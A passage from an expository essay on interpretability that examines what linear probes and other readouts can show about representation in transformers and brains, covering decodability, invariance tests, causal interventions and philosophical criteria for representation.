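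An area's activity can predict behaviour even if the information there is not yet in a usable form, because the area influences a later one that converts it. Ritchie and colleagues therefore propose using a psychological model to derive predictions about behaviour from the arrangement of the activity patterns. For example, people should take longer to classify an object if its pattern lies close to the boundary between two categories. Two studies, one using brain scans and the other magnetic recordings, found that people did take longer when the pattern was closer to a linear classifier's boundary.

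This test is more demanding than accuracy because the classifier is fitted without reaction times. It is still correlational, and an area that merely received a copy of the relevant signals could pass it. Ritchie and colleagues accept that such results do not establish what an area represents. A similar test for language models would be whether a probe's output predicts the model's mistakes. The probes for corrupted arithmetic problems did poorly on it.

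### Does the argument work better for transformers?

Some of the objections are weaker for artificial networks. A probe reads the network's exact activations rather than a blurred measurement of them. A probe on one layer at one token also has the same inputs as a unit in the next layer, apart from the rescaling step, and that unit can weight all of them. The objection about pooled signals still applies to probes on the joined activations of several layers, including some probes for belief states, because no unit receives the layers as separate inputs.

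But being available to the next layer is a very weak condition. The MLP in a transformer layer usually has several times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, so a change in almost any direction alters some unit's input at least slightly. This is true even of the direction that dominated the least-squares probe for belief states, which had a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ and virtually no effect on the output. Linear probes can therefore be greedy even when they read the network's activations exactly.

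A layer can also use information that is not linearly decodable, as the exclusive-or example showed for the MLP. Attention computes how strongly one token draws on another by multiplying linear readouts of the two tokens, so it too can respond to a combination that neither readout contains.

### Does the architecture make features linear?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture explains why linear methods succeed. Transformers pass information through linear maps, such as the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They reason that any feature read through such a map must lie in the same subspace in every context.

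Their theorem covers what they call communicable features. A feature f is communicable if several contexts c share the same value of it and some list of weights φ satisfies

φᵀW_U h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

where h(c) is the activation and g assigns a number to each value of the feature. If we write w for W_Uᵀφ, the left side is w·h(c). The feature is therefore linearly decodable by definition. The proof observes that contexts with the same feature value must have activations with the same component along w, so the relevant part of the activation lies in a fixed subspace.

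This is correct, but it mostly restates the assumption. It holds for any collection of vectors with an exact linear readout, including random vectors with random labels if there are no more vectors than dimensions. The unembedding matrix adds no constraint, because it normally has rank d, so every weight vector w equals W_Uᵀφ for some φ. The definition also needs g to assign different numbers to different values, because otherwise φ = 0 and g = 0 would make any feature with a repeated value communicable. The theorem's assumptions also omit the rescaling that models such as GPT-2 and Llama apply before these linear maps.

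A model's token scores are linear readouts of its rescaled final activation, so when the model predicts the right token, the architecture guarantees that the token is linearly decodable from that activation. This guarantee does not extend to everything the model computes in earlier layers. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used through nonlinear steps, such as attention's selection of tokens, may not follow their rule.

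In their own experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, but replaced its linear output step with a small MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20% (guessing would give about 1%). In some training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. The MLP also begins with a weighted sum, so the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that a component that begins this way can use only what a linear probe can decode.

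Saurez and colleagues also used the activation for a word such as "France" as a direction and tested whether it identified phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3-8B, with no training on labelled phrases, these directions picked the right country out of five 83% of the time and the right emotion out of six 52% of the time. Reporting only the best attention head for each task somewhat inflates these results, but they are still evidence that the model uses similar directions for a name and a description. However, static word vectors for emotion names also identified emotions in stories better than chance, so this kind of alignment does not require a transformer.

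### Four kinds of evidence

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), Pohl, Walker and colleagues divide the evidence for representation into four kinds. Their example is a neural response r that may represent the ripeness s of an apple, while n stands for other features, such as its colour. As before, H is uncertainty and I is mutual information.

| Dimension | Question | Measure | Usual test |
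|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Can one infer s from r? | I(s; r) / H(s) | Readout |
| Specificity | Does s explain most of the variation in r? | I(s; r) / H(r) | Model that predicts r from s |
| Invariance | With s fixed, is r unaffected by n? | 1 − I(n; r given s) / H(r given s) | Changing n while keeping s fixed |
| Functionality | Do later processes get information about s from r? | Causal effect | Intervention |

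Suppose an activation consists of two independent bits, one for whether an apple is ripe and one for whether it is red, each 0 or 1 equally often. The activation fully determines ripeness, so sensitivity is 1. Ripeness accounts for only one of the two bits, so specificity is ½. With ripeness fixed, all the variation comes from colour, so invariance is 0. A probe for ripeness would be 100% accurate, but this would show only that sensitivity is 1.

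**Sensitivity** is the property a readout measures best, though only as a lower bound, because a better decoder might exist. In the study by Hung and colleagues, classifiers assigned 94% of responses to the right one of eight categories. If the categories were equally common, there were three bits of uncertainty about the category before decoding. By Fano's inequality, an error rate of 6% leaves at most about 0.5 bits, so the sensitivity was at least 0.83.

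High sensitivity alone cannot identify where the brain represents something. Processing cannot add information, so the signals leaving the eye are at least as sensitive to an object's category as the later areas that depend on them. Pohl and colleagues note that specificity and invariance, rather than sensitivity, tend to increase in later areas. They also distinguish using a decoder to estimate information, which favours flexible decoders, from using it to model how the brain reads its own signals, which favours restricted ones. Much of the debate about strong and weak probes comes from this difference in purpose.

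**Specificity** requires predicting the activation from the property, the reverse of decoding. Shen and colleagues did this with an encoding probe and found that speech sounds added almost nothing to the prediction of some activations, even though an ordinary probe could still decode the sounds from them.

A readout can help test **invariance** if researchers change another feature and check whether the readout's output changes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026; not the Klein of *Decoding the Brain*) reports this test on two language models. Accuracy alone does not establish invariance. For example, let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticizes it, and let N be the same for the food. The score T + ½N is at least 1 for good service and at most ½ for bad service, so its AUC for service is 1, but changing only the opinion of the food still changes the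 score by ½.

Klein fitted many linear probes to reviews in which the opinions of the food and the service matched 90% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, nine probes for service were statistically equivalent to the best one, which had an AUC of 0.966. Edits that reversed only the opinion of the food shifted these probes' scores by 54–83% of the average gap between good and bad service. In another test, probes distinguished biographies of surgeons from those of nurses almost perfectly, but changing the person's gender shifted the scores by 9–42% of the gap between the two professions.

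When Klein fitted the service probes to reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated, the shifts for the most accurate probes fell to 2–28%. The network was the same, so much of the failure came from the probes rather than from how the network stores opinions. A failed invariance test therefore does not show that a network confuses two properties. A successful test is more informative because it shows that the activations contain a direction along which one property can be read with little interference from the other. But the test covers only the features that the researcher thought to change, and Klein's measures show what a score responds to in the text, not what the model computes with that score.

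A readout cannot establish **functionality**, because functionality concerns cause and effect. Pohl and colleagues describe experiments in which electrically stimulating MT neurons that prefer a certain direction made monkeys more likely to report motion in that direction. They also describe how damage to MT impaired motion perception. These findings are much stronger evidence that MT represents motion than decoding is, even though a classifier had been more accurate on scans of V1 than on scans of MT.

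Pohl and colleagues present these dimensions as a way to organize evidence, not as a definition of representation. A whole residual stream carries many properties at once, so it will usually have low specificity for each of them. It often makes more sense to apply the measures to the activation's component along one direction.

### What would it take for a network to be wrong?

Harding proposes three criteria for whether a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

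The possibility of error matters because researchers often want to explain a model's mistakes. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. This may be because BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If a probe classified the word's activation as a verb, the result would fit this explanation but would not confirm it. Harding therefore proposes interventions that change whether later layers process the word as a verb or a noun. If changing it from verb to noun made BERT classify the sentence as grammatical, the explanation would be much more convincing.

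This changes how to interpret a probe's errors. Researchers normally score a probe against the true labels, so calling "waltzes" a verb counts as an error. But if BERT has misclassified the word, a probe that reads BERT's representation correctly should make the same mistake. A probe that is right when the model is wrong may be reading information that the model does not use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to networks whose internal states correspond to the variables of a simple algorithm. In its example, a network wrongly treats two different inputs as the same, which may help explain its wrong answer.

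Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation. An internal state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. A probe could decode either, but a person who navigates with the map does nothing that depends on the ink, so for that person the map represents only the streets.

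Yetman requires robust behaviour but not success, which is a looser condition than Kriegeskorte and Douglas's requirement that behaviour be successful. Someone who consistently holds a map the wrong way round will get lost, but still uses it as a map. The difference matters for a language model instructed to lie, because it could use accurate information to produce false answers.

Even when a network clearly uses what a probe reads, it may be uncertain exactly what the network represents. The small transformer trained on the Mess3 process, for example, uses information about belief states. After one A, an ideal observer gives the matching hidden state a probability of 85%, so the process is in a different state 15% of the time. In those cases, the activation is misleading if it represents the hidden state but correct if it represents the probabilities that the evidence supports. An accurate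 readout of the probabilities fits both interpretations, because those probabilities are also the best available information about the hidden state.
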